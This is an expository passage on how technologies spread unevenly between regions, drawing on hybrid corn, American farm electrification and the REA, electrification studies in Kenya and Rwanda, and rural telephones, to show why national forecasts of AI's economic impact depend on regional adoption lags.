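# Uneven regional diffusion and forecasts of AI's economic impact

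## How a technology spreads between regions, and why national forecasts depend on it

Diffusion is the spread of a technology across people, firms and places after it first becomes available. It is rarely even, and some parts of a country take up a new technology years or decades before others. Economists and sociologists were studying this pattern long before artificial intelligence (AI) became a new example. A lagging region is an area that adopts a technology later, more slowly or less fully than the leading areas of the same country.

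Lagging regions matter for forecasts of AI's effect on a national economy because forecasters usually multiply several factors, including how widely firms will adopt AI. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, multiplies the gain AI brings on a task by the share of tasks it can help with and by the expected rise in the share of firms using it. It uses one adoption path per country, which averages over regions that may be years apart in adoption.

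Suppose a technology adds 10 per cent to productivity wherever producers make full use of it. If 60 per cent of the economy uses it, the country gains 6 per cent. But suppose the 60 per cent figure came from a survey of the big cities, which make up half the economy, and only 20 per cent of the other half uses the technology. Average use is then 40 per cent and the country gains 4 per cent, a third less than forecast, even though the 10 per cent estimate was correct.

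Productivity here usually means total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It rises when the same workers with the same equipment produce more. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth as the output growth that remains after they subtract the growth of measured inputs. Stokey (2021) points out in *Technology diffusion* that this remainder includes whatever they failed to measure, although a substantial part of it is surely technological change.

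A new technology does not affect economic figures until people use it. Hall and Khan (2003) go further and argue in *Adoption of New Technology* that diffusion, rather than invention, ultimately determines the pace of economic growth.

### Access, adoption and productive use

Forecasts go wrong when they confuse access, adoption and productive use. Access means being able to get a technology, adoption means using it, and productive use means using it in ways that raise output. A farmer who cannot buy seed suited to his soil lacks access. A neighbour who can buy it but plants the old kind has access without adoption. A third farmer who plants the new seed without the fertiliser it needs counts as an adopter in surveys but harvests little more than before.

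A region can lag at any of these stages, and each stage needs a different remedy. Better supply solves a lack of access, but it doesn't help when farmers have decided the seed would not be profitable.

### The S-curve

Adoption tends to start slowly, speed up, and then level off. Bryan (2024), in *Diffusion*, traces the finding back to Chapin, who plotted the spread of social innovations in 1928 and got a curve shaped like a stretched S. The usual formula is the logistic:

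a(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here a(t) is the share of people, firms or acres using the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which use settles. The speed r determines how steeply the curve climbs, and the midpoint m is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the exponential term is very large and use is close to zero. The term then shrinks toward zero as time passes, which brings use close to K long after m.

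Use follows an S-shaped curve because its yearly increase, r × a × (1 − a/K), depends on both how many already use the technology and how much room remains. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and it slows again near the ceiling because few holdouts remain. It is fastest when use reaches half its ceiling. The climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, so halving the speed r doubles that time.

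### Hybrid corn

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, turned this curve into a tool for comparing regions. He set out to explain how the percentage of American corn acreage planted with hybrid seed varied by state and year. Breeders make hybrid seed by inbreeding lines of corn for four or more years, discarding the poor ones, and crossing the rest. Farmers and agronomists of the time estimated that hybrid seed yielded 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn.

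Hybrid corn was, in Griliches's phrase, "an invention of a method of inventing". Growing seasons, insects and diseases differ from place to place, so breeders had to develop suitable hybrids area by area. Seed travelled more easily east and west than north and south, since places at the same latitude have similar growing seasons.

Griliches fitted a logistic curve to hybrid use in each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He judged each ceiling by eye and estimated the curve's other parameters statistically. He dated each area's start to the year hybrid use reached a tenth of its ceiling, which he took as a sign that farmers could buy good seed in commercial quantities. His estimates for an early state and a late one are below, with the levels of use that his fitted curves imply.

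| | Iowa | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Year use reached a tenth of its ceiling | about 1936 | about 1948 |
| Speed (r) | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Years from 10 to 90 per cent of ceiling | about 4 | about 9 |
| Ceiling (K) | 100% | 80% |
| Implied use in 1940 | 90% | under 1% |
| Implied use in 1950 | 100% | 20% |
| Implied use in 1960 | 100% | 79% |

The curves fit remarkably well, though the data may have been smoothed to fit them. Griliches reports that the government's instructions to its crop statisticians came down to "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." He read their correspondence and concluded that any smoothing had little effect, since the reported numbers still fluctuated from year to year.

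Alabama started planting hybrid corn twelve years after Iowa. Griliches warns against blaming slow southern farmers, because they had no satisfactory hybrids to buy until the middle 1940s. Seed companies went first to the places where they expected to earn the most. In the Corn Belt, the band of Midwestern states around Iowa, a salesman could visit one farm after another with large corn acreages. In the South, farms were small and scattered, corn was often a sideline, and seed companies sold through stores instead. Public research stations in most of the Southeast produced little of importance until the middle 1940s, and some states used their police powers to protect local seed companies from outside competitors. The commercial business took off in the Corn Belt, where the customers were, even though Jones, the breeder who made hybrid seed practical, worked in Connecticut.

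The statistical evidence for this account is weaker than the story suggests. Areas with dense corn planting got seed earlier, but they also tended to lie next to other early areas. At district level, Griliches could hardly tell whether companies had gone to the most profitable areas or hybrid corn had simply spread outwards. The profit explanation came through clearly only after he grouped districts by the year seed arrived. He also relied on seed company executives' accounts of their decisions, which are decent evidence, though a regression can't check them.

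Farmers determined how quickly hybrid corn spread, and they switched faster where they had more to gain. A 20 per cent improvement adds many more bushels on a rich field than on a poor one, and a farmer with a hundred acres of corn gains more from switching than a farmer with ten. The yield before hybrids and the corn acreage per farm together explained about two thirds of the variation in speed between states. Large gains are also easier to notice. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, a shorter account for general scientists, adds that almost no Iowa farmer put his whole crop into hybrids on the first try. Farmers planted a small part first and decided what to do next after seeing the result.

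The ceiling on adoption depended on much the same profits. Everyone eventually switched to the better seed where corn paid well on average, but some farmers were right not to where it paid badly. A farmer who grew corn on his worst land to feed his family, a cow and a few chickens had no use for extra bushels, so he had no reason to pay for better seed. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, use had settled at roughly 30 to 60 per cent by 1959.

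Griliches admits that poor land and poor farmers went together so closely in the United States that the data could rarely show which one slowed adoption. His best evidence that poor land was the cause is the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor but acceptance was still slow. That is only one region, though, and the same ambiguity affects any comparison of rich and poor areas.

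Sutch (2011) challenged Griliches's assumption that hybrids were clearly better from the start. *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption* re-examines the Iowa field trials and finds no unambiguous economic advantage for a farmer choosing seed in the spring of 1936. Sutch credits the early uptake to a long publicity campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company. In the drought of 1936, farmers then saw that one experimental hybrid could survive conditions that ruined ordinary corn. Seed sales in 1937 and 1938 paid for research, which produced hybrids that were better in normal years too.

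If Sutch is right, profit still explains much of the later spread, but early adoption partly created that profit, because the early states financed improvements that the late states could benefit from. Late adopters might then get a better product, provided somebody adapts it to local conditions.

### Late start, slow speed, low ceiling

Alabama trailed Iowa on all three of the curve's parameters. It started later, moved more slowly and had a lower ceiling, and these three gaps have quite different consequences.

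The fitted curves put adoption in 1950 at 20 per cent in Alabama and effectively 100 per cent in Iowa. If Alabama had started when Iowa did, with its own speed and ceiling, the formula would put it at almost 80 per cent. With only Iowa's speed it would have reached 40 per cent, and with only Iowa's ceiling, 25 per cent. Alabama was therefore behind in 1950 mainly because the seed had arrived late.

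By 1960 that problem had disappeared. Alabama was at 79 per cent, within a point or so of its ceiling, and nearly all of the remaining gap came from the ceiling. A late start delays adoption but eventually stops affecting the level of use, and a slow spread lengthens the delay. A low ceiling has little effect in the early years but limits use permanently. It is very hard to tell these three apart in the first few years of a technology's spread, which is when people want forecasts.

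The three are also not fully independent. Seed companies cared how fast farmers would buy, so they might start selling later in regions where they expected slow adoption.

Comparisons between countries give another reason to separate when a technology arrives from how intensively it is used. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied two centuries of technologies and found that poor countries now get new technologies with much less delay, but have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. Late arrival accounts for a significant part of the widening of incomes between countries in the nineteenth century, and the gap in intensity accounts for the widening in the twentieth. Regions of one country share laws, a currency and usually a language, so the result may not fully apply to them, but it does show that a technology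 can reach everywhere without the income gap narrowing.

Griliches also worried that technological change might widen regional differences in income within the United States, because good corn areas got the new seed first, accepted it faster and gained more from it. He added that the effects may cancel out if the areas that do badly with one technology do well with another.

### What averaging does to the national curve

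When regions adopt a technology at different times and speeds, the national adoption curve is flatter than any regional one. Iowa takes about four years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its adoption ceiling, and Alabama takes about nine. A country made up of these two states at equal size would take about 18 years, because Iowa would finish before adoption took off in Alabama.

Real national figures show the same pattern. According to Sutch, hybrids rose from 0.1 per cent of the country's corn acreage in 1933 to 96.3 per cent in 1960. The national change took nearly three decades, while Iowa farmers mostly completed it in five years.

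Uneven regional diffusion can make a national forecast wrong in two opposite ways. A forecaster who applies a leading region's speed of adoption to the whole country will predict the gains far too early. But a speed taken from the national history of an earlier technology already includes that technology's regional lags, so lowering the forecast for lagging regions counts them twice. Any adjustment should instead depend on whether regions will be further apart or closer together than they were with the earlier technology.

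### Use comes before the gains

Even complete data on adoption would not show how much productivity has risen. Sutch puts average American corn yields at about 25 bushels per acre before 1936 and 135 in 2000 to 2002, and they kept rising for decades after 1960, when hybrids already covered nearly all the acreage. Some of the rise came from better hybrids, but the rest also required farmers to buy synthetic fertiliser, which the new plants could absorb and needed to reach their potential, and tractors, which let farmers close up the wide paths they had left between rows for horses. Sutch thinks it is impossible to separate the contributions of seed, fertiliser and machinery, because each needed the others.

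Two regions could therefore plant the same share of their acres with hybrids and have very different harvests. Early on, a region far behind in use may also be only slightly behind in output, because the leading regions are still learning and have gained little from starting earlier.

In its 2026 review of productivity statistics, the OECD similarly argues that AI's effects on single tasks are hard to find in national figures because adoption is uneven across industries and firms, and because the gains need complementary investments. These delays add up, so a region that starts using a technology four years late and then needs five more years to reorganise its work around it contributes almost nothing within a ten-year forecast.

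## Electricity on American farms, 1920–1960

Electric power reached American towns decades before it reached American farms. The share of non-farm homes with electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1900 to 85 per cent in 1930, according to *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017). *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) puts the share of farms with electricity at only 3.2 per cent in 1925 and about 10 per cent in 1930. The farm share then barely changed until 1935, while the Great Depression cut farm incomes. It was 33 per cent in 1940, according to *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2020), and nearly half by 1945, according to *How Co-ops Electrified America*, a history in the magazine Asterisk. Lewis and Severnini put it at 95 per cent in 1955.

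The logistic formula turns these figures into speeds and dates. The estimates below are rough because each curve runs through only two points and assumes a ceiling of 100 per cent.

| | Share at start | Share at end | Speed (r) | Years from 10 to 90 per cent | Half have power by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-farm homes, 1900–1930 | 5% | 85% | 0.16 | 28 | about 1919 |
| Farms, 1925–1930 | 3.2% | 10% | 0.24 | 18 | about 1939, at that pace |
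| Farms, 1935–1955 | 10% | 95% | 0.26 | 17 | about 1944 |

Farms lagged because they started late. Half of them had electricity about 25 years after half of non-farm homes did. After growth resumed in 1935, the share of farms with electricity rose faster than the non-farm share had, and it ended at nearly the same level. Alabama's corn growers, by contrast, adopted hybrid corn late and slowly, and levelled off at a lower share.

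Farms' lag in getting electricity greatly reduced the national adoption rate. About a quarter of Americans lived on farms in 1930, so the national rate was roughly two thirds, compared with the 85 per cent that a survey of towns would have found.

### Why the lines stopped at the edge of town

A mile of power line costs much the same however few people live along it. Lewis and Severnini quote a 1925 trade publication which reckoned that a mile could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city and served three, on average, in the country. Kitchens and Fishback put the cost of rural line at $2,000 a mile before the mid-1930s. Suppose a city line cost the same:

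- With 200 customers to the mile, the line costs $10 per customer.
- With 50 customers, it costs $40.
- With three customers, it costs $667.

City lines were not identical to rural ones, but no likely difference in cost per mile would close a gap that wide.

Utilities commonly refused to build a line unless farmers paid its full cost in advance, as Asterisk describes, so each farmer's bill depended on his neighbours. At $2,000 a mile, if one of the three farms on a mile declined, the other two owed $1,000 each, which gave them a reason to decline as well. Even at the utilities' minimum estimate of $1,356 a mile, three farms owed $452 each, which few farmers could afford in the Depression.

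Power companies also expected farmers to buy too little electricity to cover the cost of the lines. Their evidence was a 1923 experiment in which the industry's trade association supervised twelve rural lines serving 359 families. The experiment lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000.

In a trial at Red Wing, Minnesota, from 1923 to 1928, eight farms received electrical service at rates that would cover costs with three customers to the mile, along with free use of household appliances and farm machines. They used 50 per cent more electricity than the organisers had predicted. The trial was small and the equipment was free, so it can't show what ordinary farmers would have bought, but it does suggest that farm demand looked low partly because farms lacked electrical equipment.

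Utilities chose their territory accordingly, and some later built lines to keep cooperatives out. In most states a cooperative could not operate where a private company already supplied power, so these companies ran what farmers called "spite lines" to a few wealthy farms. This closed the area to cooperatives and left the poorer neighbours with no supplier. Taking the best customers also raised the cost per person of serving everyone else.

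### What the Rural Electrification Administration changed

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) by executive order in May 1935 to finance power lines to farms. Its first head, the engineer Morris Cooke, expected power companies to do 90 per cent of the job, according to *Bias Against Rural America Hampered Electrification*, an article from NRECA, the electric cooperatives' national association. He offered them cheap loans on condition that they charge farmers low rates, and many did not apply because they thought they would lose money at those rates. City-owned utilities were the next candidates, but state laws and courts often kept them from building far beyond city limits.

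By the end of the 1930s, about 90 per cent of Rural Electrification Administration (REA) money had gone to farmers' cooperatives, which are non-profit companies owned by their customers. Kitchens and Fishback describe how a community got from a meeting to a working power line, and most of the steps had little to do with engineering.

Many states had no law that suited electric cooperatives, so REA lawyers wrote a model bill, which 23 states had passed by 1940. Cooperatives also had to recruit farmers who had seen many dairy and other cooperatives fail in the 1920s. Private companies sent people to meetings to frighten these farmers about what would happen if the cooperative defaulted on its loan, though a member risked only a five-dollar fee.

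Applicants then mapped the farms that wanted power, got landowners' permission to cross their land, and found a wholesale supplier. Bought power made up about three quarters of a borrower's payments, so the REA turned down applicants whose wholesale rate was too high for the project to cover its costs.

Successful applicants borrowed for 25 years at about 3 per cent, when the rate on most similar loans was 6. REA engineers redesigned the line. They doubled the distance between poles, left out bulky hardware and had crews build assembly-line style, which cut construction time by more than 60 per cent. The cost of a line fell from $2,000 a mile to $850.

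A typical project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers, or $920 a mile and $288 a customer. The standard formula for equal monthly loan payments shows how much each change was worth.

| For 250 miles and 800 customers | Borrowed per customer | Monthly repayment per customer over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Old line ($2,000 a mile) at 6 per cent | $625 | $4.03 |
| New line ($920 a mile) at 6 per cent | $288 | $1.85 |
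| New line ($920 a mile) at 3 per cent | $288 | $1.36 |

Cheaper construction accounts for over four fifths of the saving and cheap credit for the rest. The loan also mattered because it replaced an upfront payment of several hundred dollars with a small monthly charge. A farmer who could afford $1.36 a month might never have saved $625, or even $288.

Farmhouses needed wiring before they could use the new power lines, so the REA made five-year loans for wiring, and other New Deal agencies lent money for appliances. The REA also advertised electricity to farmers. *Meet Mr. Kilowatt*, published in Technology's Stories, describes a 1939 newspaper notice in which Mr. Kilowatt, presented as a tireless new hired hand, introduced himself to the farmers of Comanche County before a travelling equipment show. At the show, officials explained how to finance wiring and machines. The agency needed farmers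 to use a lot of electricity because cooperatives repaid their loans from power sales.

By 1940 borrowers from the Rural Electrification Administration had built more than 250,000 miles of line and connected over 956,000 farms. The loans carried a subsidy worth 18 to 26 per cent of their value, since private lenders would have charged more interest, but fewer than 1 per cent of borrowers were behind on principal at the end of 1942. From 1949 the agency also lent for rural telephones.

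The programme's officials wanted repayment, so they favoured projects near the existing grid, where wholesale power was cheaper, and did not start with the worst-off farms.

### How much the utilities had already done

Hirsh (2022), in *Powering American Farms*, disputes the usual account that private companies ignored farmers until the government stepped in. He shows that power companies quadrupled the number of electrified farms between 1923 and 1933, and that until 1950 private firms had run lines to more farms than the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) had. Agricultural engineers at public land-grant universities used utility money to find machines that earned farmers a profit. According to Hirsh, the REA inherited the engineers' knowledge and contacts.

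Farm electrification spread at a speed of about 0.24 from 1925 to 1930, almost the same as the 0.26 of the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) years. Had the earlier pace continued, half of farms would have had power by about 1939, several years before they did. These figures suggest, but do not prove, that the Depression held farms back and the REA only restarted growth that was already under way.

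Early growth in farm electrification does not show that it would have continued at the same pace without the Rural Electrification Administration (REA). Companies had connected the cheapest farms first, and the next ones cost more. Two early adoption figures also cannot show where growth would have stopped. Under the old terms, electrification might have continued to 90 per cent of farms or levelled off at 30, since a farm that could not pay for its share of a line would never have joined. The REA's largest effect may have been to raise that ceiling.

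Reviewers of *Powering American Farms* accept its main point but question its tone. Cater (2023) agrees that utilities did not wholly ignore farms, but notes that only about a tenth of farms had grid service by 1935 and that utilities had spent "paltry sums" on serving farms. Cater thinks the book too often takes company promoters at their word, and says utilities looked at farms mainly because of the movement for publicly owned power. Glaser (2023) adds that the book includes few voices of farmers served by private companies.

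The number of lines built by 1950 can't show whether cooperatives or private companies deserve the credit for electrifying farms. The two competed for territory after 1935, so companies built some lines to keep cooperatives from getting there first.

### What the loans did for farm counties

Kitchens and Fishback studied 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people in the parts of the country where most REA projects were. They tested whether counties where the REA had lent more per farm fared better between roughly 1930 and 1940, controlling for starting conditions, other New Deal spending, and distance from power plants and transmission lines.

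The average county with REA projects received $77 per farm in loans, in 1967 dollars. Lending of that size was associated with output per farm about 5 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and output per acre about 3 per cent higher. Farming had not recovered from the Depression, so most of the gains were smaller losses. The value of land and buildings per acre, for example, fell by about 16 per cent instead of 20. Infant mortality fell slightly faster than it would have without the loans. The effects outside farming were small. Retail sales per person rose by about 3 per cent, but retail earnings fell slightly, and the loans had no clear effect on population.

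These gains look too big for the number of farms involved. Prices in 1967 were about 2.4 times those of the late 1930s, so the average loan of $77 was worth roughly $32 at the time, against $288 borrowed for each customer. About a quarter of customers were schools, churches and shops, so the average loan would have connected something like one farm in twelve. Output on those farms would have had to rise by more than half to lift the county's average by 5 per cent. Some farms did gain a great deal, because electricity halved the labour of milking and pumped water let dry farms irrigate. But a rise of that size within four years is hard to believe, and part of it probably reflects differences between the places that could organise a cooperative in 1936 and those that could not.

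Kitchens and Fishback anticipated this objection. They argue that distance from the grid mainly determined who got loans, in which case the choice of counties would introduce little bias. Yet their two distance measures explain only 3.3 per cent of the variation in lending. Their better evidence is that counties that later got REA loans were not pulling ahead in the 1920s, before the programme existed. That rules out a long-standing advantage, but those counties could still have recovered better from the Depression.

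### Counties that got power early kept growing

Lewis and Severnini avoided the question of who organised a cooperative by studying power plants. More than 600 large plants opened between 1930 and 1960, and engineers placed them to suit cities, coal supplies and rivers. Rural customers took less than a tenth of a typical plant's output, so companies probably did not choose sites with farmers in mind, but a nearby plant made it cheaper to supply farms. Lewis and Severnini tracked what changed in 2,162 rural counties as new plants opened closer to them.

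Having a power plant ten miles closer was associated with about 25 more farm workers per county (average 2,606) and about 17 fewer manufacturing workers (average 1,526). Total employment and pay per worker hardly changed. Land values rose by about 0.45 per cent and house values by 0.5 per cent. These effects are small because they reflect a ten-mile difference in distance, not a change from no electricity to full service.

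After scaling up their figures to capture the full effect, Lewis and Severnini estimated that a typical farm would have given up 24 per cent of its annual income to have electricity. About 60 per cent of the benefit came from better homes and the rest from more productive farming. They also calculated that lines were worth building even where there were fewer than four farms to the mile.

The 24 per cent figure is sensitive to small errors because it comes from dividing one small effect by another. Being ten miles closer to a power plant raised land values by 0.45 per cent and, by the paper's estimate, raised the share of farms with electricity by only about a third of a percentage point. Dividing the first effect by the second implies that electrifying every farm in a county would nearly quadruple the value of its land. Either electricity was extremely valuable to farms, or a nearby power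 plant also raised land values in other ways. The positive effect is believable, but its estimated size is much less so.

The gain in farm revenue is also less widespread than the averages suggest. It almost disappears when Lewis and Severnini exclude counties west of the 100th meridian, roughly where the dry plains begin, or when they count only privately owned power plants. The rise in house and land values remains in both cases. This pattern is consistent with electricity improving farm homes more than farm production, except where electric pumps could bring water to dry land.

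The longer-run comparison matters more for regional gaps. Among counties that got much closer to a power plant between 1930 and 1960, Lewis and Severnini compared those where most of the change came before 1940 with those where it came later. The two groups had followed similar paths from 1910 to 1930. By 1960 both were fully electrified, and the early counties had only about 3 per cent more people, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

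The early counties then grew faster, and by 2000 they had about 15 per cent more people and 18 per cent more jobs. The population estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, from about 7 to 24 per cent. Early counties near large cities became suburbs and lost farmland. In remote areas farming grew, and retail and construction grew with it.

Lewis and Severnini suggest that early access to electricity determined where new suburbs and businesses located, and that later arrivals then went where others already were. A late start can therefore affect a region long after the gap in the technology has closed. The lasting effect was mainly on where people lived and worked. In 2000, pay per worker in the counties that got electricity early was about 3 per cent higher in retail and 6 per cent higher in manufacturing, a much smaller gap than the one in population.

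Comparing counties that got electricity early with those that got it late also can't show whether the country as a whole gained. When a family moves to an early county instead of a late one, the gap between the two counties widens by more than national output changes. A regional lag can therefore greatly affect the places that fall behind while barely changing the national forecast.

### Do poor results in Kenya just need more time?

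*Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019) found much smaller effects in western Kenya. It studied 150 communities that the grid had already reached but where about 95 per cent of households had no connection. A connection cost $398, and most households in the region had an annual income per head below $1,000. The researchers randomly chose half of the communities and offered households there discounts of randomly varied sizes.

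Almost every household accepted a free connection. About a quarter bought one at $171, and fewer than one in ten did at $284. The average connection cost $1,226 to build, so even households that paid the full price covered only a third of the cost.

As in the American countryside, the average cost of a connection fell as more households connected. By the study's formula, a single connection in a community would cost about $3,450, while connecting everyone would bring the average down to $739. But judging by what they were willing to pay, households valued a connection at only about $147 on average. Lack of credit may explain some of the gap, since the offer lasted eight weeks and a family without savings could not accept it however much it wanted power.

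Lee and colleagues surveyed the households about 16 and 32 months after connection. Apart from an effect on life satisfaction, they found no meaningful average change in the families' economic circumstances, health or schooling, though they acknowledge that effects may take longer to appear.

Auth argues in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact* that American counties also showed little economic gain in the short run, and that funders who judge by early results will miss the gains that matter. Auth is largely right about the short run. Lewis and Severnini found no short-run rise in pay either, and an experiment on individual households is poorly suited to detecting the slow growth of whole counties.

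Rwanda is a harder test of whether adoption only takes time. For *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2025) revisited 41 communities that had been on the grid for up to ten years, and for eight or nine on average. They found that 82 per cent of households close to the lines had connected, but only 51 per cent of all households in the communities had.

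The average connected household used 8.1 kilowatt-hours a month, about enough for a few lights, a radio and a phone charger. Only 4.5 per cent used any appliance to earn money. Utility records also showed that consumption fell after the first few years. Lewis and Severnini give a figure of 3,854 kilowatt-hours a year for a mid-century American household, about 40 times as much.

Time is therefore at most part of the explanation. American farmers could borrow for a milking machine, a pump or a washing machine as soon as they had the line, and they had land and livestock to use them on. Most Rwandan households had neither the loans nor a use for such machines. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020), in *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?*, reach a similar view from the Kenyan data. They find that households willing to pay more for a connection may gain more from it, and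 conclude that access is not enough without other things that let people do more with power.

The Rwandan evidence covers only ten years, compared with sixty for the American evidence, and the American gap in population was barely visible after thirty, so a similar gap could still appear in Rwanda. But the Rwandan evidence does rule out the hope that use will grow simply with familiarity. The gap in access between town and country narrowed a great deal there, while productive use hardly grew.

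### Why factories took decades to gain from electric motors

Factories, unlike farms, were in towns and could get power early, but electricity still took about forty years to have a strong effect on their productivity. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), an essay on why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s.

A steam-powered factory ran on one big engine, which turned long iron shafts along the ceilings. Belts connected each machine to a shaft. Machines had to stand close to the shafts, so owners built factories with several floors and arranged machines by the power they needed rather than by the order of the work. If one shaft needed repair, every machine on it stopped.

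The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn the old drive shafts, which saved some fuel and little else. The larger gains came when engineers put a separate motor on each machine, so that factories no longer needed the shafts or the tall buildings designed around them. Owners could then put up light, single-storey factories, lay out machines in the order that materials moved, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

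Few factory owners quickly adopted layouts designed for electric motors, because it made no sense to tear down buildings and replace steam engines that still worked. The new layouts spread mainly as firms built new plants. Power also had to become cheap, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design for it. Electric motors did not supply half of the power in American factories until about 1920, nearly four decades after the first central power station opened.

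Productivity then rose quickly. Gaggl and colleagues cite later work in which David and Gavin Wright attribute to electricity half of the fivefold increase in total factor productivity growth in the 1920s.

This explains much of the delay in productive use but less of the delay between regions. A new factory in a less developed area could in principle skip the shafts, letting a late starter catch up quickly. Gaggl and colleagues find something similar in the rural counties that high-voltage lines reached between 1910 and 1940. The lines raised the share of men working as machine operators in the average county by 3.5 percentage points and cut the share who farmed by 2.9 points. Most of the change came from rural areas.

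Lewis and Severnini found the reverse for 1930 to 1960, when nearby power plants kept people in farming and slightly reduced factory jobs. The difference is probably that early lines to rural counties served workshops and mills, which drew men away from farming, while later lines served the farms themselves and gave men a reason to stay.

Productivity surged in the 1920s while nine in ten farms had no electricity. A forecaster who expected farms to electrify along with the towns would have been badly wrong about adoption but much less wrong about output, because the factories that produced most of the gain already had power.

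## Rural telephones in the United States: early spread, retreat and recovery

American farms got telephones well before electricity, but many later gave up their telephones. In 1920 about 39 per cent of farms had one, compared with 30 per cent of all American households. By 1940 only a quarter of farms had one, and the share did not return to its 1920 level until about 1950. The figures below come from USDA's *Farm Facilities Farm Equipment*, a set of tables from the 1959 farm census, and cover the 48 contiguous states.

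| Year | Farms with a telephone (millions) | Share of all farms | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 2.50 | 38.7% | 61.9% | 19.8% | 32.0% |
| 1930 | 2.14 | 34.0% | 59.5% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| 1940 | 1.53 | 25.0% | 42.7% | 9.4% | 28.0% |
| 1945 | 1.87 | 31.8% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |
| 1950 | 2.06 | 38.2% | 61.5% | 16.1% | 50.9% |
| 1954 | 2.33 | 48.8% | 70.6% | 26.2% | 67.2% |
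| 1959 | 2.41 | 65.0% | 80.8% | 45.3% | 80.7% |

### How farmers got telephones first

The telephone began as a business tool for cities. The Bell System, a group of companies under the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), held Alexander Graham Bell's patents and had no competitors until the basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894. As a result, according to Mueller's *Universal Service in Telephone History* (1994), rural areas had 62 per cent of the population but 3 per cent of the telephones in 1895, and businesses had nine in ten telephones. Bell's managers were following the model of the telegraph, which linked the main commercial centres and never reached households.

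After Bell's patents expired, independent companies opened exchanges in the small towns Bell had ignored. Small exchanges were cheap to run because signalling and maintenance became harder as a hand-operated exchange grew. Farmers could also build their own telephone lines, which they could not do with power lines. A 1902 newspaper article reproduced by the State Historical Society of Iowa describes a Wisconsin farmer whose telephone cost him $19, when farmers strung the wire and set the poles themselves.

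Many of these farmers' lines belonged to mutual companies, which their users owned. The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) later lent money to replace them. According to its own history, *Rural Telephone Service* (1974), 20 or more households often shared one circuit, so everybody could listen to everybody else. Some lines ran from fence posts to dead trees, and some used the fence wire itself. On certain lines, according to *Cassier's Magazine* (1907), the operator rang every house at about seven in the evening and read out the time, weather, news and market prices of farm produce.

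By 1907 farmers and other rural groups had set up 17,702 small systems, and commercial independents had opened 10,109 public exchanges. That year independents controlled 49 per cent of the country's telephones.

### Why rival companies wanted farmers

Mueller argues that telephones reached the countryside quickly because the competing networks did not connect to each other. Bell refused to connect its lines to its rivals' lines, and courts did not force it to. By 1898 the organised independents had stopped asking for connections, since they had reached many small towns first and did not want to share them.

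A merchant with a Bell telephone could not call a farmer on an independent line, so he had to subscribe to both systems or do without that customer. Each new subscriber therefore made only one network more useful, and companies gained by reaching unserved places first, keeping the price of joining low, and building lines between neighbouring towns. If the networks had been connected, signing up a farmer would also have improved the rival's service, and companies would have had less reason to hurry.

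Bell's own records support much of this. One Bell manager told colleagues that once they had the farmers on their exchange, they would have the merchants too. The Bell company for New York and Pennsylvania offered to connect farmers' own lines for $2 a year, while independents charged $10. A Bell official in the Southwest admitted that his company had built exchanges and lines it "ought not to have constructed" except to make its service more valuable than its rival's. Bell opened about 4,500 exchanges in places with fewer than 10,000 people between 1894 and 1907.

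These records are good evidence that rivalry pushed Bell into the countryside, but weaker evidence for Mueller's claim that the lack of connection between networks mattered more than competition itself. Mueller bases that claim mostly on the companies' incentives. Stenberg (2000), in *Telecommunications in Rural Economic Development*, treats the refusal to connect as a handicap for farmers, who could not call the nearby town. Both effects could have happened at once, with companies building more lines that each reached fewer people.

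In 1920, 86 per cent of farms in Iowa had telephones, compared with 6 per cent in South Carolina. Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, found that average farm value accounted for 29 per cent of the variation between states, and the independents' share of telephones in 1907 accounted for 13 per cent. The 13 per cent may partly reflect independents choosing states where farmers already wanted telephones. Mueller concludes that other social and economic differences must also have contributed.

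Competition ended because subscribers disliked having two systems. Businesses had to pay for two telephones, and states and cities began to approve mergers. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law. State commissions, which by then regulated telephone companies, also kept new companies out. In 1912 Ohio's commission stopped a company from setting up in the village of New Washington, although the company offered lower rates and had the village government's support.

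### One million fewer farms with telephones

Fischer (1987), in *Technology's Retreat*, calculated that one million fewer farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920, and that at least a third of the farm homes that once had a telephone lost it. Farm closures explain little of this, because the number of farms with a telephone fell by 39 per cent over the two decades, while the total number of farms fell by only 5 per cent (*1964 Ag Census*).

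*Technology's Retreat* draws on sources including memos by AT&T's statisticians, a federal study of what farmers paid for telephone service, and surveys of farm families' spending. These sources bear on the main possible causes of the decline in rural telephones, which are falling income, rising charges, decaying lines, and the car.

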